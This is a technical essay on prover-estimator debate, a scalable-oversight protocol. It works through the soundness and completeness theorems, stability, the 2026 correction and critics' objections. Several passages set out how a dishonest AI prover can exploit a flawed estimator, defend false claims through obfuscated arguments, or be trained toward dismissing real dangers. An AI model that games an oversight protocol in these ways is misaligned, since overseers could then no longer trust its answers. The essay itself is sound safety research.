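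If it switched to honest play, it would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), where ε is a small number that allows for the questions on which stability or provability fails. The switch can't gain it more than α, so

w ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)ρ^(d+1).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to ε/ρ^(d+1) and require α to be smaller than that. The right-hand side is then less than 5ε, and the prover answers correctly with probability

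P(A(x) = L(x)) > 1 − 5ε,

where A(x) is the prover's answer and L(x) is the correct one. If ε is 1%, the prover is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions. In the two-level software debate, that would require η to be about 0.003, and α to be smaller still.

The prover's average reward gives some indication of how training is going. When the estimator responds well, an average close to 1/ρ^(d+1) means that nearly all the prover's answers are correct. An average well above that, such as the 0.415 in the software example, means that the estimator is making mistakes the prover can exploit, so the reward is a poor measure of the prover's accuracy.

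For the same reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. This way, the prover trains against an estimator that has had time to adapt to the prover's current strategy.

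## How the estimator can answer arguments it cannot refute

The soundness half of Theorem 6.1 requires an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, even when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some circuit not vastly larger than the prover can compute these probabilities.

### One flaw among ten subclaims

The dishonest primality argument can also use ten intervals that stop at the number's square root. Only the smaller of the two prime factors lies in that range, so exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. The estimator can determine that the number is not prime but cannot factor it.

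The estimator gives the original claim a probability of 0. It then estimates that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is 0. This matches the estimate for the original claim, so the prover earns nothing from the consistency check.

The prover now has to pick an interval and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If it cannot factor the number either, the subclaim it picks will be true nine times in ten. If it says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 each of those nine times and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Saying 90% is too high also gives an average of zero.

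If the prover splits its interval into ten smaller ones, each has a 1% chance of containing the factor, so the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 99%. If the prover splits one of those intervals into ten again, the estimator gives each new subclaim 99.9%. In general, when the prover reaches a true subclaim, the estimator's probability is off by 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two.

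In earlier recursive debates, an honest debater who picked an interval without a factor lost outright. Here, a person confirms that the interval contains no factor, and the estimator loses only 0.001 because it had already rated that claim 99.9% likely. The prover also earned nothing at the opening, where the correct answer would have earned 1/ρ^(d+1).

### Why separate probabilities fail

Suppose instead that the estimator could only give each subclaim its own probability, and that the software treated the subclaims as independent. Ten subclaims at 90% each would then have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of all being true. For q subclaims at 1 − 1/q each, the chance is (1 − 1/q)^q, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as q grows. The prover could say that the original estimate of 0 was too low and gain the difference in every debate.

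Lower probabilities would only shift the loss elsewhere. To bring the chance that all ten subclaims are true down to 1%, the estimator would have to rate each at about 63%. But each is true 90% of the time, so the prover could pick any of them, call 63% too low and gain 0.27 on average.

The 2025 rules let the estimator make each probability depend on the answers that the software had drawn so far. It could give the first subclaim 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first came up true, and so on down to 0 for the tenth if the other nine came up true. These probabilities express the belief that exactly one subclaim is false. But the debate then continued with the conditional probability of the chosen subclaim, and a prover could exploit that by always choosing the tenth. One time in ten, the tenth subclaim's probability would be 0, and the prover would gain 0.9 on average by calling it too low. Otherwise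 the probability would be 1, and the prover would gain 0.1 on average by calling it too high. Overall, the prover would gain an average of 0.18 without knowing anything about the factor.

Under the 2026 rules, the debate continues with the chosen subclaim's overall probability in the joint estimate, which is 90% whatever the software draws.

### Passing every test the prover can run

Equal odds work only if the prover knows nothing about where the factor is. Suppose the number has 2,048 bits and both sides know that each prime has 1,024 bits. The smaller prime must then be more than half the square root, so the lower five intervals contain no factor. If the estimator ignored this, the prover could pick one of those five, argue that 90% is too low an estimate for "no factor here", and gain 0.1 every time. A better estimator would assign 100% to each of the lower five and split the probability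 of a factor among the upper five.

Indistinguishability makes this requirement precise. Let x be a question together with the claim and subclaims under debate. Let z be a combination of true and false answers, g(x) the correct combination, and h(x) the estimator's distribution over all 2^q combinations. A test f takes x, z and h(x) and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's h is (δ, F)-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test f in a family F,

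|E[f(x, z, h(x)), with z = g(x)] − E[f(x, z, h(x)), with z drawn from h(x)]| < δ.

Both averages are over the training questions. In a debate, F contains every test that a small circuit can compute using q calls to the prover's strategy.

The definition comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which examines what predictions about individual people mean. A cancer patient given a 70% chance of surviving five years either survives or does not, and nobody can repeat the experiment. The paper therefore compares real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the predictions. If no efficient test can tell the two apart, nobody can refute the predictions from the data. For example, suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient method can tell which. Predicting 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test.

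Dwork and colleagues show that this requirement is closely related to multicalibration, a condition from research on fairness. Multicalibration requires, for example, that about 90% of the cases a predictor rates at 90% turn out true, both overall and within every group of cases that the tests can pick out. For the intervals, "the lower five" is such a group.

They also warn that a predictor can pass every test and still be a wrong model of the world. In the patient example, the 50% prediction is wrong for every patient. Because such a predictor can pass, the estimator can defend itself against a flaw it cannot find, but its probabilities may give a person no information about where the flaw is.

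### Correcting the estimator until no test works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator's probabilities by repeated correction:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all 2^q combinations, for every question.
2. Look for a test whose average on the true answers differs by at least δ from its average on answers drawn from the current probabilities. If there is none, stop.
3. Change the probabilities in the direction that narrows this gap. If the test scores higher on the true answers, raise each combination's probability in proportion to its score, and otherwise lower it.
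4. Replace the result with the nearest set of valid probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1. Return to step 2.

In a simple example, an argument has two subclaims, A and B. Exactly one is false, with A and B equally likely, and nobody can tell which. At first, the estimator assigns a probability of 25% to each of the four combinations of true and false. A simple test returns 1 if the subclaims are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. It always returns 0 on the true answers, but it returns 1 half the time on answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities.

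With a step of 0.25, the correction lowers each matching combination's probability to zero. The four probabilities then add up to 50%, so step 4 adds 12.5 percentage points to each. A second correction of the same size removes the matching combinations altogether.

| Combination | Start | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Only A false | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
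| Only B false | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Both false | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

The result is the same kind of estimate as in the ten-interval example. Only a test that can locate the flaw could still distinguish this estimate from the truth.

Many of the tests come from the prover's own behaviour, which is why Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the method as playing the prover against itself. Suppose the prover can secretly factor the number. If all ten estimates are 90%, it picks the interval that contains the factor, says 90% is too high, and gains 0.9 while defending a false claim. The construction can use this behaviour as a test. It runs the prover on each question and lowers the probability of the subclaim for whichever interval the prover picks. Eventually that probability is close to 0, and the prover gains almost nothing by picking that interval. The estimator can therefore use the prover's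 ability to factor without learning to factor itself.

### Why the corrections run out

The process has to stop because every correction brings the estimates closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount. Let D measure the distance from the truth as the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all combinations, averaged over all questions. For each question, the truth gives one combination a probability of 1 and the rest 0, so D starts at 1 − 1/2^q.

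Suppose a test finds a gap of at least δ, and let s be the size of the correction. Expanding the squares gives

new D ≤ old D − 2sδ + s² × 2^q.

The term −2sδ is the progress made by moving in the right direction. The last term allows for overshooting, and it contains 2^q because a test can change the probability of every combination by up to s. Setting s to δ/2^q makes D fall by at least δ²/2^q. Step 4 cannot undo this progress, because the true probabilities are a valid set, and moving the estimates to the nearest valid set never takes them farther from any other valid set.

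D starts below 1 and cannot go below 0, so there can be at most 2^q/δ² corrections. For two subclaims and a δ of 0.1, that is 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a standard theorem about online gradient descent, a method of improving a guess step by step as new errors are found. They use steps that shrink over time and get a bound that grows at the same rate, with a constant factor of 9.

D does not have to reach zero. In the table, it falls from 0.75 to about 0.56 and then to 0.5, where it stays because the prover cannot identify which subclaim is false.

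Each successful test uses up at least δ²/2^q of a total that starts below 1, however many other tests are possible. The estimator's size therefore does not depend on how many different provers could exist.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this additive method over the one in *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which also handles outcomes with more than two possible values but multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. The *Beyond Bernoulli* method needs computation proportional to the number of combinations, 2^q, times the logarithm of the number of tests. When the provers are neural networks, that logarithm is at least about as large as the number of weights. For a network with a trillion 16-bit weights, it would be about 16 trillion. The additive method replaces the logarithm with a second factor of 2^q, which is only 1,024 for ten subclaims.

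### How large the circuit becomes

To answer a new question, the estimator repeats all the corrections in order. Each correction evaluates one test on all 2^q combinations, for a total of about 2^(2q)/δ² evaluations. A test can be a circuit of size O(nq), where n is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add another factor of 2^q for writing out the whole distribution, which gives the 2^(3q) in Theorem 6.1. That factor may be unnecessary, since each correction already produces a probability for every combination.

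The circuit stays this small because each correction uses the previous estimate only once. Dwork and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that the size would grow much faster if tests could also query the predictor about other cases, because each correction would then need a separate copy of the circuit built so far for every query. With two queries per test, the circuit would at least double with each correction, and 100 corrections would multiply its size by more than 10³⁰. Dwork and colleagues prove that growth of roughly this kind is unavoidable in general, under a plausible assumption about the difficulty of a standard counting problem.

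In prover–estimator debate, the prover sees only the probabilities for the current subclaims, so the construction that needs less computation applies. A protocol that also let the prover question copies of the estimator about unrelated claims could lose this advantage.

The exponential dependence on q is probably harder to remove. In *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, Chen, Chung and Liao (2018) studied a closely related problem in cryptography, where a simulator must imitate ℓ hidden bits well enough to fool a family of tests. They built a simulator about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the tests, where ε is the allowed gap. They also proved that any simulator that uses the tests only as black boxes and meets a mild further restriction must be this complex, up to logarithmic factors.

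With ℓ equal to q, their result suggests that some factor of 2^q is unavoidable, though perhaps not 2^(3q). For ten subclaims, the two differ by a factor of about a million. But the problems differ because tests in a debate also receive the estimator's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large the estimator has to be when the stability parameter ρ is held constant.

### Adding up the errors

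A small circuit can compute the prover's reward by running the prover's strategy, so the reward is itself a test. The rest of the soundness proof uses this.

At the opening, replacing the random bit with the correct answer changes the prover's average reward by less than δ, since otherwise the reward would be a test that tells the two apart. The prover's average opening reward is therefore less than

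P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + δ.

In each later round above the leaves, the prover's reward depends on how the estimator's new distribution compares with its earlier probability, p. Replacing the combination drawn from the new distribution with the true answers again changes the average reward by less than δ. The fixed rule M_D then gives the true answer to the parent claim, so the prover is in effect betting on whether p was too high or too low. But p came from the estimator's distribution one level up, which also passes every test, so this bet earns less than δ on average. The average reward is therefore less than 2δ per round. At a leaf, a person's judgement replaces the random draw, so only the bet on p remains.

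The printed proof adds these errors up to (2d + 1)δ and sets δ to η/(2d + 1), so that the total stays below the chosen margin η. Counting the leaf separately gives (2d + 2)δ, which hardly changes the result. For two levels and a margin of 0.01, δ must be about 0.002. Deeper debates need smaller errors in each round, which is why the estimator's size includes the factor d²/η².

The proof constructs the estimator one level at a time, starting from the top. At each level, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and picks one. These choices determine which claims appear at the next level, and the estimator's probabilities there only have to be right on average for those claims.

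### Knowing that a good estimator exists

Nobody can carry out this construction for the problems that matter most. Step 2 requires knowing how each test scores on the true answers. In the prime number example, that means knowing which intervals contain factors of each number in a large sample. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "cannot be run", because finding the truth may take exponential computation.

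The finished estimator can run without access to the truth because its circuit already contains the corrections. The proof shows that such a circuit exists and puts an upper bound on its size, but finding it is a separate problem. In the same way, a short program that prints the factors of RSA-2048 exists, since it only has to contain two large numbers, but nobody knows how to write it.

For some problems, planted questions such as products of known primes could supply the missing data, as long as the prover treated them like real questions.

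Forecasting usually avoids this difficulty because the outcomes eventually become known. A hospital can wait five years and record which patients survived. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for this setting. After each forecast, the algorithm receives the outcome and uses it to make the next forecast, without assuming that outcomes follow any fixed law.

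One example is forecasting daily rainfall in all 50 US states. The forecasts have to match each state's average rainfall and how rainfall in each pair of states varies together, according to a large family of tests that use weather data. The average error after T days is proportional to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many days gives a tenth of the error.

This algorithm cannot simply serve as the estimator. After a debate, people have judged only one leaf, and the truth of every other subclaim remains unknown. The rainfall tests are also weaker than the ones a prover can use. Each rainfall test involves at most two states, so the algorithm can make its forecasts without listing the roughly 10¹⁵ combinations of fifty yes-or-no claims. In a debate, whether a claim holds can depend on all its subclaims together. Even with just three subclaims, two distributions can give the same probabilities for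 every subclaim and every pair, while one gives a 25% chance that all three are true and the other gives 0%.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked whether a proof that small estimator circuits exist might be too weak to matter in practice. The theorem does not settle this, because it does not show that training will find the right estimator. It shows only that defending against obfuscated arguments does not always take vastly more computation than making them, at least when q is small.

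### One prover and an average over questions

An estimator that is perfect for one prover may fail against another. For example, the prover that can factor numbers picks the interval containing the factor, so the estimator learns to give whichever interval the prover picks a probability close to 0. If the prover switches to picking the next interval, that estimator gives a true subclaim a probability close to 0, and the prover gains almost 1 by saying the probability is too low. A different estimator can handle the new strategy, but only if it is chosen after the prover's strategy is fixed.

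The estimator's computation also includes its calls to the prover's strategy. If that strategy takes ten times as much computation to run, the same number of calls takes ten times as much.

The soundness bound is also an average over the training questions, so it allows large errors on a few of them. In the two-level software debate, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.296, and setting ε to 1% gave a margin η of about 0.003. A prover with a false answer could earn almost 0.296 on one question in a hundred and stay within that margin, if it gained nothing on the rest. The theorem allows this even if those are the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm, and it does not cover a different mix of questions after training.

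Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that an average guarantee is the best possible, but they have not proved it. The ten intervals show why they are probably right. Suppose the prover always picks the third interval and calls the 90% estimate for it too high. On one number in ten, that interval contains the factor, and the prover gains 0.9 by luck. On the other nine, it loses 0.1. An estimator that cannot tell these numbers apart could prevent the lucky gain only by lowering its estimate for the third interval on all ten. A prover could then gain on the other nine by calling the new estimate too low.

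## What stability demands of an honest argument

An estimator that cannot factor a number can still defend itself by saying that exactly one of ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. A dishonest estimator can give the same answer when all ten subclaims are true. It then calls the true main claim certainly false, even though its probability for each subclaim is off by only 10 percentage points. How much an honest prover can gain from such small errors depends on how the main claim follows from its subclaims. Stability measures this dependence, and the completeness half of Theorem 6.1 requires the honest prover's argument to be stable.

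### How far a small error can spread

The estimator's error on one subclaim is the probability that its joint estimate gives to the wrong answer for that subclaim. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every possible joint estimate,

P(M_D gives the wrong answer for the parent) ≤ ρ × (the largest error on any one subclaim).

In the example above, the largest error is 0.1 and the parent is wrong with probability 1, so ρ is at least 10. The bound has to hold for every joint estimate because the estimator may choose any of them, including one in which errors always coincide or never do. The Lipschitz constant K sets a similar limit, but for a whole program rather than a single split.

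ρ must be at least 1 unless the parent's answer does not depend on the subclaims at all. If reversing a set of subclaims would reverse the parent, and the estimator assigns probability ε to all of them being wrong together, then each of those subclaims is wrong with probability ε, and so is the parent.

### Why an honest prover keeps its reward

The honest prover answers the question correctly. At each level, it says "too low" if the current claim is true and "too high" if it is false, then picks the subclaim where the estimator's error is largest. It can do this because the decomposition is 𝒜-provable, so it knows the right answer to every claim.

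Number the estimator's errors from the bottom of the debate. Its error at the leaf is ε₁, its error on the claim above that is ε₂, and so on up to ε_(d+1) for the original question. The prover's average rewards are then as follows:

- **Opening:** (1 − ε_(d+1))/ρ^(d+1), because the random bit matches the correct answer with probability 1 − ε_(d+1).
- **Consistency check at level k:** at least (ε_(k+1) − ρε_k)/ρ^k. The estimator's earlier probability was off by ε_(k+1). Its new estimate makes the parent wrong with probability at most ρε_k, by stability, and the prover collects the difference.
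- **Human check:** ε₁.

The middle expression equals ε_(k+1)/ρ^k − ε_k/ρ^(k−1). When the levels are added up, the amount subtracted at each level cancels the amount added at the next. The last subtraction is ε₁, which cancels the reward from the human check. Everything after the opening therefore adds up to at least ε_(d+1)/ρ^d, and the prover's total is at least

1/ρ^(d+1) + ε_(d+1)(ρ − 1)/ρ^(d+1).

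The first term is the reward that Theorem 6.1 guarantees. The second is the amount the estimator loses through its initial lie, and it is never negative because ρ is at least 1. In the two-level software debate, where ρ was 1.5 and the initial error was 0.8, the formula gives 0.296 + 0.119 = 0.415, the same total as before. If ρ is exactly 1, the estimator neither gains nor loses by lying.

### Calculating ρ

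Li and colleagues found that ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity, which is the study of how many of its inputs an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose reversal would reverse the parent. Each sensitive block is assigned a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight of all the blocks.

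An estimator can use these weights to lie by multiplying them by a small ε and giving each block the resulting probability of being wrong. No subclaim then has an error above ε, but the parent is wrong with probability ε times the total weight. Every other way of lying corresponds to some choice of weights, so no estimator can do better.

Another way to calculate ρ is to give each subclaim a score so that the scores in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the scores is ρ. When both methods give the same total, that total is ρ.

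When a claim depends on a majority vote of three subclaims and all three are true, reversing any two reverses the result. Each of the three pairs can have a weight of ½, for a total of 1.5, and giving each subclaim a score of ½ also adds up to 1.5, so ρ is 1.5. When a claim requires all q subclaims to hold and they all do, reversing any one reverses the result. Each subclaim can have a weight of 1, so ρ is q.

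In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a claim about a drug needs the support of most trials, and two-thirds support it. To overturn that majority, at least a sixth of all the trials would have to be wrong, and these would have to be among the two-thirds that support the claim. Dividing two-thirds by one-sixth gives a ρ of 4.

| Rule for the parent claim | Subclaims | How many are true | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
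| All must hold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All must hold | 10 | 9 or fewer | 1 |
| At least one must hold | 10 | 1 or more | 1 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Majority | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority | 99 | 99 | 1.98 |
| Majority | 99 | 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 50 |

For votes, ρ depends far more on the margin than on the number of subclaims. In a large vote where a share f of the subclaims is true, ρ is about f/(f − ½). That is 2.25 when 90% of the subclaims are true, 6 when 60% are, and 51 when 51% are.

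The first two rows show that the two answers to one question can differ greatly. A prover who says that a ten-step argument is wrong can point to the bad step, and the estimator cannot hide its error by spreading it over the other nine, but a prover who says the argument is right must defend all ten. The protocol fixes ρ and therefore the rewards before anyone knows which answer is correct.

### Chains of necessary steps

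Arguments in which every step must hold have the highest possible ρ for their width, and splitting them differently does not reduce ρ^d. If a prover splits a proof of about a million steps into ten parts at each of six levels, ρ is 10 and ρ^d is a million. Splitting the proof in half at each of 20 levels lowers ρ to 2, but ρ^d is 2²⁰, which is still about a million.

Setting ρ below the argument's real sensitivity does not help either. Suppose ρ is 1.5 and an honest prover defends a true claim with ten necessary steps and one level of splitting. If the argument were stable enough, the theorem would guarantee the prover 1/1.5², or 0.444. But a dishonest estimator can call the claim certainly false and say that exactly one step is wrong. The prover then earns nothing at the opening or from the consistency check. A person confirms whichever step the prover picks, and the prover earns 0.1.

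A dishonest prover with an obfuscated ten-step argument averages zero against the same estimate, so the protocol separates the honest chain from the obfuscated one by only 0.1 on average. With six levels of ten steps, the difference is one millionth, which is also the chance that a judge who checked one step at random would find a single flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest formal proof for arguments of this kind. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step, so it doesn't matter how much depends on any one of them. Formal proof suits mathematics and some software, but it helps less with a legal argument or a security review, where much of the difficulty is deciding whether the formal statement captures what people care about. Doubly-efficient debate can also handle chains of reasoning, as long as the honest debater can write out the whole argument and people agree on nearly every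 step.

### The 2025 definition

The first version of the protocol, from June 2025, defined stability differently, using the conditional probabilities that the estimator gave under the old rules. If every conditional probability was within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier answers were, the parent's probability had to be within ρε of the truth. In this version ρ was less than 1, and the main theorem set it to ½. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an estimator who believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

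A majority vote easily meets this condition. If each of three true subclaims has a 10% chance of being answered wrongly, whatever the earlier answers were, then at least two are answered wrongly only 2.8% of the time, so ρ is 0.28.

Now take an estimator whose errors all occur together. It gives a probability of 10% to all three subclaims being false and 90% to all three being true. Each subclaim still has an error of 10%, but now the majority does too. The old definition excludes this estimate because if the first subclaim comes up false, the second is certain to come up false too, and that conditional probability is off by 100%. The new definition depends only on each subclaim's overall probability, so it includes the estimate, and ρ must be at least 1.

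The estimator's probability for the parent claim can fall further if its errors on the subclaims coincide in pairs. It can then assign 90% to each of three subclaims but only 85% to the claim that a majority of them are true. No decomposition can guarantee 95% on the parent claim when the estimator assigns only 90% to each subclaim.

This can happen even when the pieces of evidence are independent. If three clinical trials are sound and unrelated, a dishonest estimator can still claim that they probably fail together. A person eventually judges only one leaf, and that judgment can show that one subclaim's probability was wrong, but not that the claimed correlation was.

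### The 2026 correction

The July 2026 version reports an error in the main theorem and credits Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun with finding and fixing it. The three later wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen.

The estimator with coinciding errors exposes a gap in the printed 2025 proof of completeness. Under the old rules, the honest prover looked at the conditional probabilities along the one sequence of answers the software had drawn, and picked the subclaim with the largest error. Nine times in ten, the software would draw "true" for the first subclaim. The probabilities for the other two would then be exactly right, and the largest error along that sequence would be 10%. The proof established only that the errors were small along the drawn sequence, but it applied a definition that required them to be small along every sequence. The other sequence, in which all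 three subclaims come up false, contains an error of 100%.

The new rules close this gap because they use each subclaim's overall probability instead.

The correction also made the rewards grow much more slowly from level to level. The old proof allowed for an honest prover that lost everything it could at every level before it caught the estimator, so each level's reward had to outweigh all the earlier ones combined. With ε at 0.1 and ρ at ½, rewards grew 80-fold per level. In a two-level debate, the honest prover's guaranteed reward was less than two millionths of the reward available at the leaf. In the new proof, the losses at one level cancel against the gains at the next, so a factor of ρ is enough. The guarantee for the two-level software debate is 0.296.

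### The voting theorem

The correction also removed the protocol's most general source of stable arguments. Under Theorem 8.3 of the 2025 version, any argument that people could check in polynomial time could be made stable if every human judgement in it had enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. The method replaces the single judgement at each step with a majority vote over several, and repeats the voting at every level. It goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build reliable circuits out of unreliable parts.

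If a chain has ten necessary steps and the estimator's conditional error on each is at most 1%, the chain can be wrong 9.6% of the time without voting, almost ten times the error on a single step. With three independent pieces of evidence for each step, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The whole chain is then wrong at most 0.3% of the time, so ρ is 0.3. With three pieces per vote, the evidence needed triples at each level, so six levels would require 3⁶, or 729, pieces for each original judgement.

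Under the new definition, voting makes the chain worse. An estimator can concentrate its errors on pairs of votes for the same step, and it can make different steps fail at different times. Each step's majority has a ρ of 1.5, so a chain of ten has a ρ of 15, compared with 10 for the chain without voting. Voting on the conclusions of three complete ten-step arguments also gives a ρ of 15.

The July 2026 version no longer contains the theorem. Stable arguments still exist, such as a conclusion that rests on many trials, where most of the trials support it and a person could judge each one directly. But there is no longer a general method for turning an ordinary chain of reasoning into a stable argument, even when every step has plenty of independent evidence.

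### A simpler protocol with the same limit

Li and colleagues asked whether a different protocol could do better, and published one in October 2026. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Its opponent calculates ρ for that split, assuming those answers are correct. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d levels, a person checks the prover's answer to a single question.

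The opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to the score described above. If the prover's answer to the parent claim is wrong, some of its answers to the subclaims must also be wrong, and together those form a sensitive block. The scores in that block add up to at least 1, and all the scores total at most ρ, so the opponent picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the opponent catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, while an honest prover with a stable argument always wins.

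The opponent only has to understand how the claims fit together, not which subclaims are false or how likely they are, so the protocol doesn't need an estimator whose probabilities pass every test the prover can run. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. However, one debate may reveal little. With a ρ of 1.5 and six levels, the opponent catches a lie at least 8.8% of the time, and 50 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. With a chain of ten steps per level, the chance of catching a lie in each debate can be as low as one in a million.

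Li and colleagues also proved that so many queries are unavoidable if human judgement is a black box. Their bound applies even when the judge and an honest opponent work together and can see the whole tree of claims. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf contains a different question, the pair need at least 0.8ρ^d queries to reach the right answer with 90% probability. For the chain with a million leaves, that is at least 800,000 queries.

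The count includes the opponent's predictions of what people would say, so it does not contradict the result that doubly-efficient debate requires asking a person only one question. In that protocol, the debaters still go through all q^d leaves.

Human judgement is not completely a black box to a model that has learned to predict it. The bound also does not account for what the opponent may know about the subject. An expert may recognise a false lemma without checking the steps below it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could go beyond this limit by using the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover.

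### Barnes's objection

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes explained why she thought the 2025 result should not much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. She found the reference to avoiding obfuscation in the paper's title somewhat misleading, and said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She also described two broad reasons for hope.

The first is that obfuscated arguments may rarely come up in practice. They might be hard to construct for an arbitrary claim, or there might usually be a compact and stable honest argument for anything the debaters know. Barnes thought counterexamples to this second possibility were easy to find, though perhaps rare. She cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing a translated text. The evidence for preferring one translation may be spread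 across patterns in millions of sentences. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Her second hope is for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know where a flaw was. The proof that a fast primality test works is long, and every step has to hold. But someone who understands the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, whereas nobody can quickly tell whether a given interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that could detect this difference could rely on long, fragile arguments whenever the debaters understood them.

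Prover–estimator debate only partly uses that difference. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim, but this is not enough to earn a good reward. The proof of the primality test is a chain, so its ρ equals its width. The guaranteed reward is therefore tiny, even if the prover understands every line. Barnes's 2020 example thus remains unsolved, as she said.

Irving agreed with her. He thought the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he wanted more experiments with people, along with datasets built to bring out obfuscated arguments. Pfau objected that if obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, this should be significant news to most people who had worried about them. Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem.

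Both have a point. Proving that obfuscated arguments need not benefit a debater on average is real progress. But Barnes asked how to reward the honest side, and the 2026 correction strengthened her case on that question by removing the voting theorem.

Another reader asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is lying. The quantity ρ^d reflects both stability and compactness, since a more fragile argument has a larger ρ and a deeper one has a larger d. She also read the 2025 definition as ruling out any argument in which errors accumulate. The 2026 definition allows such arguments, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls steeply as ρ rises.

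Nobody has measured how often stable arguments exist for the questions people would want to ask. Pfau proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge cannot, and they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof, so the judge cannot tell which proof is in the textbook by checking the mathematics. The honest debater has to appeal to what makes a proof natural or standard, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like.

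### Useful, safe, or both

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". The soundness bound supports this in a narrow sense, because it also covers fragile arguments. If no stable arguments exist, the prover's average reward stays low, and the developers can see that training has failed.

The 2025 version already contained one exception. The voting theorem replaced each judgement with a vote, which gives the right answer only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that people would have to know the evidence was independent to trust the result, and that queries to the human-judgement oracle could not verify this. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short note by an independent student, works out what happens when the evidence is not independent. If a shared flaw makes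 all the pieces wrong together 1% of the time, the majority is wrong 1% of the time no matter how many pieces there are. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the errors, even an unlimited number of votes is worth no more than 100 independent ones. When the vote is wrong, the debate would reward the prover for agreeing with it.

The distinction also depends on what a model learns when the truth has only an unstable argument. Suppose a prover reviews software changes, half of which are safe. A change is safe only if ten checks all hold, so "safe" has a ρ of 10 and "unsafe" has a ρ of 1. The protocol has one level and sets its rewards for a ρ of 1.5. An estimator that exploits the fragile arguments can reduce an honest prover's reward to 0.1 on the safe changes, but the prover still earns at least 0.444 on the unsafe ones, so its average reward is at least 0.272. A prover that calls every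 change unsafe is right half the time, and soundness limits its average reward to about 0.222.

Honesty is still rewarded, but the difference is only 0.05. If both answers had arguments with a ρ of at most 1.5, the difference would be 0.222. With six levels of ten checks, it falls to half a millionth, and a careful reviewer could hardly be distinguished in training from one that objects to everything.

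A reviewer that objects to everything is useless but arguably safe, but the same incentives can also lead a model to dismiss real dangers. Suppose the question is whether an attacker could break into a system, and the attack works only if all ten of its steps succeed. The argument for "yes" is then fragile, because a single failed step would make the answer "no". Training would give the model almost no reason to report a real attack instead of always saying that the system is secure. Someone could check whether the attack works by carrying it out on a test system, much as a proof checker can settle a mathematical claim. But nobody can test some warnings in advance, such as a warning about a chain of events that would lead to an accident, and rejecting a true but unstable argument for one of these is a failure of safety.

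## How large the overhead is in numbers

In prover–estimator debate, the prover doesn't have to write out a whole argument, but the estimator has to produce probabilities that the prover cannot beat. Theorem 6.1 gives an upper bound on the computation this takes. For the two-level software debate, which has only nine test results at the bottom, the bound is about seven billion calls to the prover's strategy. The protocol can therefore save computation only on long arguments, and how long they must be depends on the width q and the stability parameter ρ.

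### Combining the two theorems

Theorem 6.1 promises an estimator of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where η is the margin in the soundness bound. For Theorem 6.2, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε controls how often the prover may be wrong. Substituting this into the first formula gives the estimator's size:

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² · ρ^(2(d+1)) / ε²

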